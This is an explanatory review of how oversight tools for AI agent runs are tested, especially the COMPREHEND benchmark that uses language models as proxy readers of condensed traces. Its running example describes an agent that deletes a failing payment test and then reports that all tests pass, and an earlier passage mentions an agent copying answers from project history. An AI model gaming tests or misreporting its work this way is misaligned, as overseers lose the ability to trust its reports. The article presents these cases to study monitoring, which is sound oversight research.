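# Language models as proxy readers of agent runs, and how far they can stand in for human reviewers

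## Agent runs, oversight tools and the model that reads in a person's place

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It chooses a step, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, takes in the result and chooses the next step. Researchers and software companies now build oversight tools to help the people responsible for that work follow it. Developers can test an oversight tool by giving it to people and checking whether they understand the agent's work better. Some instead give the tool's output to a second language model, ask that model questions about the work, and count the correct answers. The second model is a proxy reader because it answers in place of a human overseer. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but its scores may not reflect how well people would understand the same material.

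### Runs and traces

An agent run is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from the user's request to the end, including its tool calls and their results. The log of a run is its trace, also called a transcript or trajectory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a typical trace as containing the task instruction, the agent's comments as it works, its tool calls and the output of each tool. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) adds timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). Some traces also contain the model's written reasoning.

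Reading the full record of a run matters because the outcome doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. Both runs count as failures, but the second is far more dangerous. Success can also mislead, as when an agent "fixes" a bug by copying the answer from the project's own history.

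The length of agent runs makes them hard to review. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) worked with twelve of their own sessions with an agent. The traces totaled 112 megabytes, and the median trace held about 6 million tokens, more than any model in their set-up could take in at once. They chose the sessions for their size, so many everyday runs will be shorter, but nobody is going to read a log that long from top to bottom while the agent is still working.

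### What an oversight tool does, and what it costs to test one

An oversight tool turns a trace into something a person can follow, such as a summary page, a graph or a search interface. The text or page it produces is a view. Many tools build views from a schema, a fixed set of fields that they extract from the trace and display. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's page shows the agent's goal, its current activity, anomaly warnings, running counts, and a summary of each episode with links to the log. VibeTrace, the subject of *From Watching to Steering* (2026), draws the run as an interactive diagram. One participant in its expert study could see from the diagram that his agent had finished a technical investigation but had never turned the results into a web page, and that giving it write access would fix this.

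Overseers want a view of an agent run to answer monitoring questions, such as which files the agent has changed, what the last error was, and which tool calls are still unanswered. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants looked up facts like these, once in a new interface and once in an existing dashboard, while the researchers measured time and accuracy. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and prepared two runs for each task, so that neither the order nor the quirks of one run would distort the result. However, only two people saw any given run in any given interface.

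Testing oversight tools with people is worthwhile because it turns up results unwelcome to developers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking a computer-using agent's work. The resulting interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, which a study measuring only speed and confidence would have missed.

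Human review is expensive, though. In 1998 the US government ran a large evaluation of software that summarizes text. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports that 51 professional analysts each spent roughly 16 to 20 hours judging whether texts and summaries were relevant to a topic. Together they spent roughly 800 to 1,000 hours on news articles of at most 2,700 words. The median trace in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's collection is more than a thousand times longer than the longest of those articles. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that many researchers now use language models to assess agents' work because human evaluation costs so much. One commercial model read Pakhomov and Nijkamp's view of twelve sessions, once each, for 42 cents in total.

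### Reader, judge and monitor

Language models do several jobs in this field, and the literature does not distinguish between them. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop's code because a test of the payment page keeps failing. The agent edits three files, but the test still fails. It then deletes the test, runs the remaining ones and reports that all tests pass. A request it sent to the shop's trial server is still unanswered.

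A *proxy reader* receives a view of this run and a monitoring question, such as which tool calls are still unanswered. It replies that the request to the trial server is outstanding. A script compares the reply with the log and marks it correct. The mark counts as a result for the view, because the experiment measures whether the view lets a reader find the fact.

A *model judge* receives all or part of the trace, with an instruction to rate the agent's work. It might give the agent a failing grade for removing the test instead of repairing the code.

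A *monitor* searches this run and thousands of others for behaviour that needs attention, such as tampering with tests, and flags the run so that a person can look. Some false alarms are acceptable because a person can check a handful of flagged runs, but missed cases are more dangerous. For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to design the search to miss as little as possible.

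The same model could do all three jobs, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. Dubois and colleagues use "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, during a run or afterwards, and note that others call the model-based kind a judge or an autograder. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), the "reader" is a model that lists what a person would need to know to understand an agent's reply, then looks for the answers and reports the gaps. This is much closer to judging the reply than to being tested on it. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) comes closer to a test, asking a model whether a summary contains enough information for a reader to answer a given question. The model never has to answer the question itself, so a summary can get credit for an answthat no reader has extracted from it.

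Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish their reader from models that judge traces, which they note have performed poorly. They say their reader assigns no scores; it only reads the view and gives answers, which a fixed procedure then grades. This is a good defence of the grading, but it does not show that a person reading the same view would find the same answers.

### From condensed articles to model readers

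The idea of judging a text by the questions a reader can answer from it is much older than AI agents. In *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992) tested whether people could work from automatically condensed text as if they had read the original, and concluded that a fairly simple program could produce extracts good enough for this purpose.

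The government evaluation of 1998 included a question-answering task with a stricter design. For each of three topics, an evaluator wrote questions that any relevant document ought to answer and marked the passages in the source documents that answered them. The teams building the summarizers received the topics and the documents but not the questions, which kept them from tailoring a summary to the test. The evaluators then compared each summary with the answer key by hand. In the lenient version of the score, a partly correct answer earned half a point:

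answer recall = (correct answers + 0.5 × partly correct answers) ÷ questions answered in the key

The evaluators in this task checked whether the summaries contained the answers, rather than testing people who had read them. Mani and colleagues also found that a program measuring the overlap between summary and answer key produced scores that correlated with the evaluators' scores at above 0.97, and they considered this a promising route to automatic evaluation.

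Two decades later, *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) replaced the human reader with a reading-comprehension system that answered questions from the summary. People still wrote the questions, which concerned the central entities in the news story. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) automated that step too. One model generated questions from a reference summary, another answered them from the summary being tested, and the score was the share of correct answers. COMPREHEND, the test in *Parsing the Stream*, applies this method to agent runs, using a program to draw both questions and answers from the run's log.

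Each step made the test cheaper and moved it further from any human reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a way to say how far. They were writing about explanations of machine-learning models, where researchers had the same habit of declaring something understandable without asking anyone, and they divided evaluations by who takes part and what the participants do:

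| Kind of evaluation | Who and what | Example for an oversight tool |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task | Developers use the tool to supervise their own agents |
| Human-grounded | People on a simplified task | Volunteers answer monitoring questions from a view |
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formal stand-in | A language model answers the questions |

A proxy reader belongs in the bottom row because the middle row is for tests with people, even though the model performs the same task as the volunteers. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of method in question. They also allow such tests when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp leave human subjects to future work, so their test can be justified by the method's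 immaturity, but not yet by the stronger reason that experiments with people have validated this kind of method.

The objection does not apply when the view is intended for a model, such as an automated monitor that will read summaries instead of full logs, because the test then uses the real user rather than a proxy. The problem arises when a model reader's score is presented as evidence that a tool helps people.

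### What "standing in for a person" can mean

A claim that a model can stand in for a human reviewer may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most demanding claim about reading is that the model gives the *same answers* as a person would, mistakes included, when given the same view and the same question. This claim is vaguer than it looks, because where people disagree there is no single human answer for the model to match. When 14 of the analysts in the 1998 evaluation judged the same full-length articles, they were unanimous on only 16.6% of the decisions.

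*Same ranking.* If people do better with tool A than with tool B, the model does too. This is enough for a developer choosing between two designs.

*Same decision.* In a real review, the model would stop the run, undo the change or accept the work in the same cases as a person.

The ranking can hold while the answers fail to match. Imagine that a person and a model each answer ten questions from view A and ten from view B:

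| | Person answers correctly | Model answers correctly | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | Questions 1–7 | Questions 4–10 | 4 of 10 |
| View B | Questions 1–4 | Questions 7–10 | 2 of 10 |

The model and the people both score 7 with view A and 4 with view B, so they agree that A is better. Yet they match on only 6 of 20 items. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Two readers who are each right on 11 of 20 items would agree by chance on 50.5% of them. The observed agreement of 30% therefore gives a kappa of about −0.41, which is well below chance. A developer who only wants to choose between the views would pick A either way. But a developer who relies on the model to find view A's weak spots will fix the problems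 behind questions 1 to 3, while people will keep having trouble with 8 to 10.

Real data show a similar but less stark pattern. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five model judges with human votes on 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine systems. The models were judges rather than proxy readers, and the contests did not involve agent runs, but the same arithmetic applies. The median kappa between a judge and the human votes was 0.217, which is poor. Two of the judges still ordered the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.889 (1 means an identical order), but another judge's correlation was only 0.167. A judge that agrees weakly with people on single items can therefore still rank systems well, but it doesn't always.

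If the disagreements are spread evenly over the tools, they tend to cancel out. Mani and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees in which rankings of search systems stayed fairly stable even though the people assessing documents disagreed. If the disagreements favour one kind of tool, the ranking will be wrong however many questions the test contains. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) documents such a case in search, where model judges placed every system based on a language model above a group of reference systems, the reverse of the order from human assessments. A proxy reader with a similar bias towards one style of view would mislead a developer in the same way.

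Agreement on answers does not settle the decision either, because nobody gives the reviewer a list of questions in a real review. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. It also summarizes a small study in which software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. A proxy reader given the view of the payment repair and asked which files the agent deleted may well name the missing test, but a tired developer who sees "all tests pass" at the top of the same page may accept the work without asking that question.

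## How a reader test works, from trace to score

COMPREHEND, which Salesforce AI Research published in September 2026, turns an agent's log into a score in four stages. A program extracts facts about the run from the log, and another turns some of those facts into questions with known answers. A language model then answers them from a limited amount of text, and a script grades its answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp built the test to evaluate the observer page of their own system, tracelab.

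### From the log to the answer key

The agent framework in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's study writes its log as a long text file, with one record for each block of content, such as a message, a tool call or a tool's result. A parser converts each record into a typed event, an entry labelled with its kind and linked to related entries. For example, a result is linked to the call that produced it. The parser sets damaged lines aside and counts them. The system then goes through the events once, in order, and keeps a running summary, called the run state, of the goal, the files touched, various counters and the calls still waiting for a result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this step folding.

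Parsing the ten largest logs, 104 megabytes in all, into 16,737 events took 0.4 seconds on a single processor core. Parsing also prevents errors that are easy to make when working from the raw file. For example, the framework repeats a message's token count on every block of that message, so adding up the raw records can overstate the tokens used by a factor of up to 3.49.

A question builder then generates six types of monitoring question, together with their answers. The payment repair described earlier, in which the agent deleted a failing test and left a request to the trial server unanswered, might produce this answer key:

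| Question | Grading method | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user request | Substring | Fix the failing payment test |
| Number of turns | Exact match | 1 |
| Most-used tool | Exact match | File editor |
| Files touched | Set-F1 | Three edited files and the deleted test |
| Last error | Substring | The message from the failing payment test |
| Unanswered tool calls | Set-F1, or "none" | The request to the trial server |

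Twelve sessions with six questions each would give 72 questions. Two sessions lacked an answer for one type, which left 70.

A program computes the answer key, so nobody has to label the sessions by hand or settle disagreements between labellers. But the key and the view come from the same parsed events, so a file edit that the parser missed would be absent from both. A model reading the view would then get full marks for an incomplete list, while a model that found the edit in the raw log would lose points for including it.

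Pakhomov and Nijkamp have some evidence that this rarely happens. On the real logs, the parser linked 3,669 of 3,671 tool calls to their results, and the other two calls came at the end of a file, where no result had arrived. They also built a set of synthetic sessions in which the program that writes the log also records the correct answers. The parser's answers matched these in every session for the number of turns, the most-used tool, the files touched and the latest request. The last error and the unanswered calls have no such independent check.

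### What the reader receives

The reading model gets one of three renderings of a session. The *raw tail* is the end of the log file, exactly as the framework wrote it. The *compact log* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp's "flat log") covers the whole run in condensed form. Their system produces the *compiled view* from the run state.

A limit of 100,000 characters applies to the raw tail and the compact log. Some limit is unavoidable because the median log, at about 11 megabytes or 6 million tokens, is too long for a single call. Log text uses many tokens because it is full of escape characters and other punctuation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured only 1.73 characters per token. At that rate, 100,000 characters come to 57,800 tokens, and the model with the raw tail gets less than 1% of a typical log.

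Still, the cap could have been larger. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) had already tested several models that accepted more than a million tokens. A million tokens would have covered about a sixth of the median log instead of a hundredth. The model would still have missed most of the session, but it might have found more of the files and recent errors.

The compiled view is so short that the budget hardly matters. The twelve views together came to 57,000 input tokens for the larger of the two readers, about the length of a single raw tail. The raw tail is also at a small disadvantage because it includes the work of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), which the view and the compact log leave out. Some of its budget may therefore go to activity that the questions don't cover.

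The readers were two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model read every session once in each condition and answered all of the session's questions in the same call, for a total of 72 calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp switched off extended reasoning, so the results are for models that could not work through a count before answering.

### Grading a list

Exact match suits a number or a tool name, but a reader that counts 61 turns when there were 62 scores zero, the same as one whose count is far off. Substring match looks for the expected text anywhere in the reader's answer, so it allows extra words around a quoted error message, but a correct paraphrase can still fail.

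A list of files calls for partial credit. Set-F1 provides it by comparing the set of files that the reader names with the set in the answer key. Precision is the share of the named files that are correct, and recall is the share of the key's files that the reader names. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

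For two sets this simplifies to:

set-F1 = 2 × correct files named ÷ (files named + files in the key)

Suppose the agent in the payment repair touched `payment.py`, `cart.py`, `config.py` and `test_payment.py`, and a reader answers `payment.py`, `cart.py` and `README.md`. Two of its three files are correct, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the four files in the key, so recall is 1/2. Set-F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 4), or about 0.57.

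The formula discourages padding. If the project contains 40 files and the reader lists them all, recall rises to 1 but set-F1 falls to 8/44, or 0.18. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses a similar overlap score for the customer records that an agent cites as evidence, to reward coverage without padding. A model judge does the scoring in that benchmark.

However, Set-F1 gives every file the same weight. A reader that lists the three edited files but misses the deleted test, which the developer most needed to hear about, still scores high, at 6/7, or 0.86.

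The score is undefined if the key is empty and the reader names nothing, because the formula divides zero by zero. For the question about unanswered tool calls, "none" is therefore the correct answer when every call has a result.

### Results, and where the gap comes from

The overall score is the plain average over the 70 questions. Both readers did far better with the compiled view:

| Reader | Raw tail | Compact log | Compiled view |
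|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.479 | about 0.62 | 0.871 |
| Haiku 4.5 | about 0.48 | about 0.52 | 0.850 |

The views were also cheaper to read. Sonnet took in 779,000 tokens across the twelve raw tails, at a cost of $2.37, against 57,000 tokens and $0.42 for the views. Input shrank about 14-fold but cost fell only 5.6-fold, because the model's output and the fixed costs of each call did not shrink with the input. Haiku read the twelve views for $0.08, roughly a thirtieth of what Sonnet cost on the raw tails, and scored higher than Sonnet did on them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp left the thirtyfold ratio out of their abstract because it mixes the effect of the view with the price difference between the models.

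Scores on individual questions explain the gap better than the average does. Given the raw tail, Sonnet correctly identified the latest user request in ten of the twelve sessions (0.833), because a user's last message is usually near the end of the log. It scored 0.126 on the files touched, about what a reader would score by naming one correct file out of fifteen and nothing else (0.125).

This is what we would expect from the size of the records. In the ten largest logs, an event averages about 6,200 bytes, so 100,000 characters hold around 16 events, from sessions that average almost 1,700. No reader, human or model, can reliably list the files touched over 1,700 events by looking at the last 16. Scores for identifying the most-used tool and the last error fall in between, since the end of a log contains good clues to both. The published averages imply that Sonnet scored about 0.48 on those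 two question types taken together.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp used the compact log to check whether any rendering of the whole run would do as well as theirs. Sonnet's score on the files rose to 0.705, but the turn-count score stayed at zero and the score on the latest request was lower than with the raw tail. Overall, the compact log scored 0.25 below the view for Sonnet and 0.33 below it for Haiku, even though it gave Sonnet eight times as many tokens. The missing start of the log in the raw tail therefore only partly explains the view's lead. The view also benefits from precomputed counts and from having a field for everything the questions ask about.

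Even so, neither reader scored perfectly with the view. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a simple script with no language model could look up all six answers in the run state and score about 1.0. With the view, Sonnet scored 1.0 on the latest request, the most-used tool and the files, but the published averages imply a score of only about 0.63 on the turn count and the last error. The information was available, so those errors come from the reading model or from how the page presents the two fields.

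Length can also hurt a reader even when no text has been cut to fit a cap. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding decisions that a user should check. One part of the benchmark consists of 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model receives the session only up to that objection and has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it, using either the original trace or a view that groups related events. The inputs averaged about 54,000 tokens, close to COMPREHEND's budget.

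Working from the original trace, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42.2% of the longest third. The organized view helped at every length. Sonnet 5, one of the eight models, improved from 48% to 60% over all 100 sessions. That is a gain of 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.39 for COMPREHEND's view. The tasks are too different to subtract one gain from the other, and in this benchmark no field of the view holds the answer. But the comparison suggests that organizing a trace helps moderately by itself, and that a large part of COMPREHEND's gain comes from text the raw-tail reader never received.

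### The question that "none" answers

The question about unanswered tool calls, one of six question types, contributes almost nothing to the comparison. In eleven of the twelve sessions every tool call had its result, so the correct answer was "none". A reader that always replied "none" would score 11/12, or 0.917, without looking at the session. The score on this question was 0.917 in every condition.

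Including the question makes the view's advantage look smaller than it is on the others. Sonnet's overall gap is 0.871 − 0.479 = 0.392. The twelve questions about unanswered calls add the same 11 points to both totals, so they can be taken out:

| Sonnet 5 | Points on 70 questions | Without the 12 questions | Average on the remaining 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled view | 61.0 | 50.0 | 0.862 |
| Raw tail | 33.5 | 22.5 | 0.388 |

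The gap widens from 0.39 to about 0.47. Pakhomov and Nijkamp weight the five remaining question types equally and get averages of 0.850 and 0.385, which is almost the same gap. For Haiku, their averages are 0.815 and 0.382.

So the flaw works against the view, and correcting it strengthens the result. An overseer would want to know about a call that never came back, because it may mean that the agent is stuck or that a payment or deployment is in an unknown state. But with only one positive case, COMPREHEND cannot establish whether the view helps anyone notice such a call. A reader that always replies "none" agrees with the key on 91.7% of the sessions, but its chance agreement is also 91.7%, so its Cohen's kappa is zero.

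This is easy to fix. Every tool call is unanswered between the request and the result, so cutting the same twelve logs off at those points would provide as many positive cases for the question as needed. It would also better match the situation the test is meant to represent, in which an overseer checks on an agent that is still working.

### How firm the numbers are

Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated the whole experiment and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the rerun:

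| Reader | Raw tail | Compiled view |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.51 (0.42 to 0.61) | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.93) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 (0.39 to 0.54) | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.88) |

They used a bootstrap to see how much the average score varies. It draws twelve sessions at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, calculates the average score, and repeats this many times. Drawing whole sessions is the right choice because questions about the same session are not independent. A hard-to-read log tends to lead to several wrong answers at once.

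The intervals for the view and the raw tail do not overlap for either reader. However, they only account for uncertainty about which of these twelve sessions happen to be in the sample, not for variation between one call to a model and the next. In the rerun, scores moved by 0.013 to 0.051 from the first run, which gives a rough idea of that variation. The gap between the view and the raw tail is far larger, at 0.37 or more. The two readers' scores on the view differed by 0.02 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, similar in size to the changes between runs, so the data are little help in judging how far a better model improves on a cheaper one.

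The intervals also don't extend to anyone else's sessions. All twelve logs come from a single agent framework, and the authors acknowledge that choosing them for their size maximizes the raw tail's disadvantage, because a smaller share of a longer log fits into the budget. They had also tested the parser on some files from the same pool and run a pilot on three of its sessions (0.889 with the view, 0.347 with the raw tail). They fixed the questions and the grading before scoring the main experiment, but they still class these results as exploratory. Outsiders cannot check the results because the logs are private.

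The synthetic sessions exist for that reason. Anyone can regenerate the twelve logs from the published code, byte for byte, and rerun the test:

| Reader | Raw tail | Compact log | Compiled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.673 | 0.722 | 1.000 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.944 |

The order is the same as on the real logs, but the raw tail does better on the synthetic sessions. This would be expected if the budget limits its performance, because the median synthetic session is 1.1 megabytes, so 100,000 characters cover about 9% of it, compared with 1% for the real logs.

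The synthetic logs do not closely resemble real work, however. Tool calls make up 46% of their events, compared with 19% in the real logs, and they contain no records of the agent's reasoning. The median synthetic session has 14 errors, while errors are rare in the real logs. With so many errors, the latest one will usually be near the end of the file, so the question about it should be easier to answer from the raw tail. The replication confirms that a short budget hides whole-run facts, but it adds no evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary use.

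### Is the reader really not a judge?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp base their distinction between their reader and a model judge on one result from TRAIL, a benchmark of annotated agent traces, where the best model scored only about 11%. They take this as evidence against letting language models assign scores, but not against measuring what a model can read.

The TRAIL result does not fit this argument very well. Deshpande and colleagues at the AI evaluation company Patronus AI collected 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. A model receives an entire trace and has to list each error's location and type. The 11% is the best model's joint accuracy, which requires both to be right. The task measures the model itself against an answer key made by people. The model mostly fails to find the right place in a long log, which is a reading problem.

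TRAIL also had the models rate each trace overall. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the 11% result, correlated with human ratings at 0.46 on one half of the benchmark and 0.82 on the other (1 would be a perfect linear match). Other models ranged from 0.74 down to below zero. These results are uneven, but if anything they suggest that the best model was better at giving an overall score than at locating errors. The 11% is therefore at least as much evidence against proxy readers as against judges.

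The argument still holds in part, because a model's mistake cannot corrupt COMPREHEND's answer key, whereas a model judge's mistake would directly affect the score. Anyone can also rerun COMPREHEND's grading and get the same result, which makes its numbers easy to audit.

When the view is meant for people, however, the reader is a measuring instrument, as a judge would be, and its mistakes are measurement errors. Sonnet, for example, had trouble with the turn count and the last error. A person looking at the same page might read the turn count off the screen, in which case the test has underrated the view, or might overlook it too.

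### The missing reader

Newer models still do badly on TRAIL when they read a trace in one go. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three of them in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. GPT-5.4 scored a joint accuracy of 14.6% on web research traces and 1.4% on the longer software traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.6% and 0%. Between 23% and 29% of the software traces did not fit into the models' context windows.

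Madvil and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 examine each step of the trace separately and combined the results with some checks on the whole run. The share of its reported errors that were in the right place rose from 29% to 82% on the research traces, and from 7% to 86% on the software traces. They work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and were testing their own method. The measure counts only the errors a system reports, so it does not penalize missed ones. They also found faults in TRAIL's answer key, such as the same malformed tool call being marked in different places at different steps. Even after heavily discounting these results, the same model did much better when it did not have to process the whole trace at once.

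This matters for COMPREHEND because its raw-tail condition allows only one call and no tools. Splitting the log across several calls would be possible but expensive. The median log contains 110 blocks of 100,000 characters, and each of Sonnet's raw-tail calls costs about 20 cents, so reading every block once would cost about $22 per session.

A reader with a search tool could instead open the log file, search for every record of a file edit, and list the file names. It could count the turns with a one-line command. A program can compute the answers to all six of COMPREHEND's questions from the log, since that is how the answer key was made, and writing such programs is routine work for a current model. A developer with an 11-megabyte log would probably do the same, or ask an assistant to do it, rather than read the last 1% and guess.

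Pakhomov and Nijkamp name a reader that can use tools and make several calls as the natural next baseline, but they have not run it. It would probably score much higher than 0.479, judging by the TRAIL figures and the nature of the questions.

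## Who writes the questions, and what the tool's schema covers

COMPREHEND has six types of question about a run, and the page it tests has a labelled place for the answer to each. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that they designed the questions together with the page's schema. This makes a high score hard to interpret, because a page that contains the answers will do well whether or not anyone supervising an agent needs those facts.

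In the payment repair, for example, the page would list `test_payment.py`, the test the agent deleted, among the files touched. A reader that copies out the list gets full marks, but the developer needs to know that the file was deleted. Marking deletions would improve the page without changing its COMPREHEND score.

### What a co-designed test can establish

A good score on such a test still shows that the parser extracted the facts from the log, the page kept them, and the reader found them among everything else there. Any of these steps can fail, as Sonnet's trouble with the turn count and the last error shows. But the score isn't evidence that these six facts are the ones overseers need. Pakhomov and Nijkamp concede that their benchmark cannot distinguish a view that preserves what observers need from one that only contains the answers to the benchmark's questions.

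The way the answer key was built also explains why a script with no language model could score about 1.0. Automatic grading requires questions whose answers a program can compute from the log, and a developer can print any such answer on the page. Automatic grading therefore biases the test towards questions that the tool can already answer. No simple program can work out why the agent abandoned an approach or whether a change was safe, so such questions are left out without anyone having judged them unimportant.

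The token counts have a similar weakness, because a view can be made "arbitrarily cheap", in the paper's words, by omitting whatever the test doesn't cover. Sonnet's input averaged about 4,750 tokens per session with the view and 65,000 with the raw tail, a reduction of about 14-fold. A page containing only the six answers might need 300 tokens, a reduction of about 200-fold, and would probably score as well or better. But it would be useless to an overseer with any other question.

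For these reasons Pakhomov and Nijkamp claim only that the saving in tokens and cost, not the gain in accuracy, will carry over to other settings, provided the schema covers what the overseer asks. They don't estimate that coverage, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the saving would remain in practice.

Their compact log addresses part of the problem. Readers scored lower with it than with the view, so condensing the whole run isn't enough to match the view. But the readers answered the same six types of question from both, so the comparison cannot expose a bias in the questions. The authors also say they did not test whether a different structured summary would do as well. A fairer test would compare the view with a page from another team that chose its own fields, with readers answering both teams' questions from both pages.

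### Human readers don't remove the problem

Designing the questions and the tool together can affect a test with people just as easily. For the user study in *AgentGUI*, the developers wrote 14 or 15 questions about each run, covering the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, its terminal commands and debugging. Their interface has an activity feed, a timeline, a file browser, a console and a debugging panel, so readers have an obvious place to look for each type of answer.

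However, this study has a control that COMPREHEND lacks. The comparison dashboard displayed the same categories of information, and the researchers told participants where to find them. Since both tools covered the questions, the study measured how quickly participants could find a fact they knew was there. They took 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% correctly with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard, though a single score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. These results are useful evidence about layout, but they don't show whether overseers want to know these things.

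Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, started from the users instead, interviewing 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents almost daily and whose runs lasted from a few minutes to over 19 hours. All of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why, and understanding what it had produced. They also struggled to connect the work to their research goal. Some had built their own aids. One kept a file of objectives that the agent had to consult at every review, and another had a system to check each task against its original specification.

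Suh and colleagues built a tool around these three difficulties and asked 14 people to rate it. Participants reported understanding the agent's decisions, its outputs and their links to the goal better than with a standard workspace that combined a chat with the agent's output files. The rating questions again match the tool's design, but this is much less worrying because both come from what users said they lacked. A tool should answer the questions its users have. The match becomes a problem when those questions come only from the developers' own choice of fields.

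The study's ratings record how well people think they understand a run, not whether they are right. The participants were also reviewing finished research runs. Someone checking on a coding agent halfway through may care more about pending calls and recent errors, which COMPREHEND's questions do cover.

### Testing the schema against other people's questions

*Schema coverage* is the share of an overseer's real questions that the tool's fields can answer. Nobody has measured it for COMPREHEND's page, but other studies provide some questions to compare with its six fields. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugger for coding agents, gave participants 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a partly successful run. The table sets some of its questions, and some needs from the two studies above, against the closest field:

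| What an overseer might ask | Source | Closest field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent change when it first edited a certain file? | *AgentStepper* | Files touched | The change itself |
| Which packages did it install during the run? | *AgentStepper* | None | Everything |
| What feedback followed its first test run, and how did it react? | *AgentStepper* | Last error | Earlier errors, and the reaction |
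| How did it divide its time? | *AgentGUI* | Number of turns | Durations |
| Which directions did it rule out, and why? | Suh and colleagues | None | Everything |
| Did the work serve the goal? | Suh and colleagues | Latest request | Any comparison of the two |

The six tested fields don't fully answer any of these questions. This doesn't mean that coverage is zero, because the examples are not a random sample of what overseers ask, and the page also has summaries of episodes, with links to the log, that might answer several of them. COMPREHEND doesn't test those summaries, though they may well be the most useful part of the page for questions like these.

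COMPREHEND's example questions cover names, counts and the latest item of some type. Questions in the other studies also cover the content of a change, the order of events and the reasons for a choice, which are missing from COMPREHEND's examples.

### How much coverage is enough

A view with gaps can still be the better choice if it helps enough with the questions it covers. Let *c* be schema coverage. On covered questions the view has some advantage over the alternative, such as the raw tail, and on the remaining questions it has a disadvantage. The view has the higher average score when

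c × advantage on covered questions > (1 − c) × disadvantage on the rest

Solving for *c* gives the break-even point:

c > disadvantage ÷ (advantage + disadvantage)

In COMPREHEND, Sonnet scored about 0.87 on covered questions with the view and 0.48 with the raw tail, an advantage of 0.39. There are no figures for uncovered questions, so suppose, for illustration, that a reader scores 0 on them with the view, because the answer isn't there, and still scores 0.48 with the raw tail. The view's disadvantage on those questions is then 0.48, and for the view to do better overall, *c* must exceed 0.48 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.55. A view that answers fewer than 55% of an overseer's questions would do worse than the last 1% of the log, despite its large lead in the published test.

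The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Alternative to the view | Its score on all questions | View's score on uncovered questions | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tail | 0.48 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Raw tail | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Compact log | 0.62 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Reader that can search the whole log (invented score) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.92 |

The last row is a guess, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't run that baseline, but it shows why the baseline matters. The better the alternative, the fewer questions a view can leave uncovered. But if the raw tail is just as useless as the view for the uncovered questions, for example because they all concern the first hour of a long run, the view has no disadvantage on them and any coverage above zero is enough.

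The formula also treats all questions as equally important, though they rarely are. Suppose an overseer has nine routine questions and one serious one, which is whether the agent removed a safeguard. The overseer considers the serious question ten times as important as each of the others. A page that answers only the routine questions covers 90% of the list but only 9/19, or 47%, of its importance, which is below the break-even point of 0.55 in the first row.

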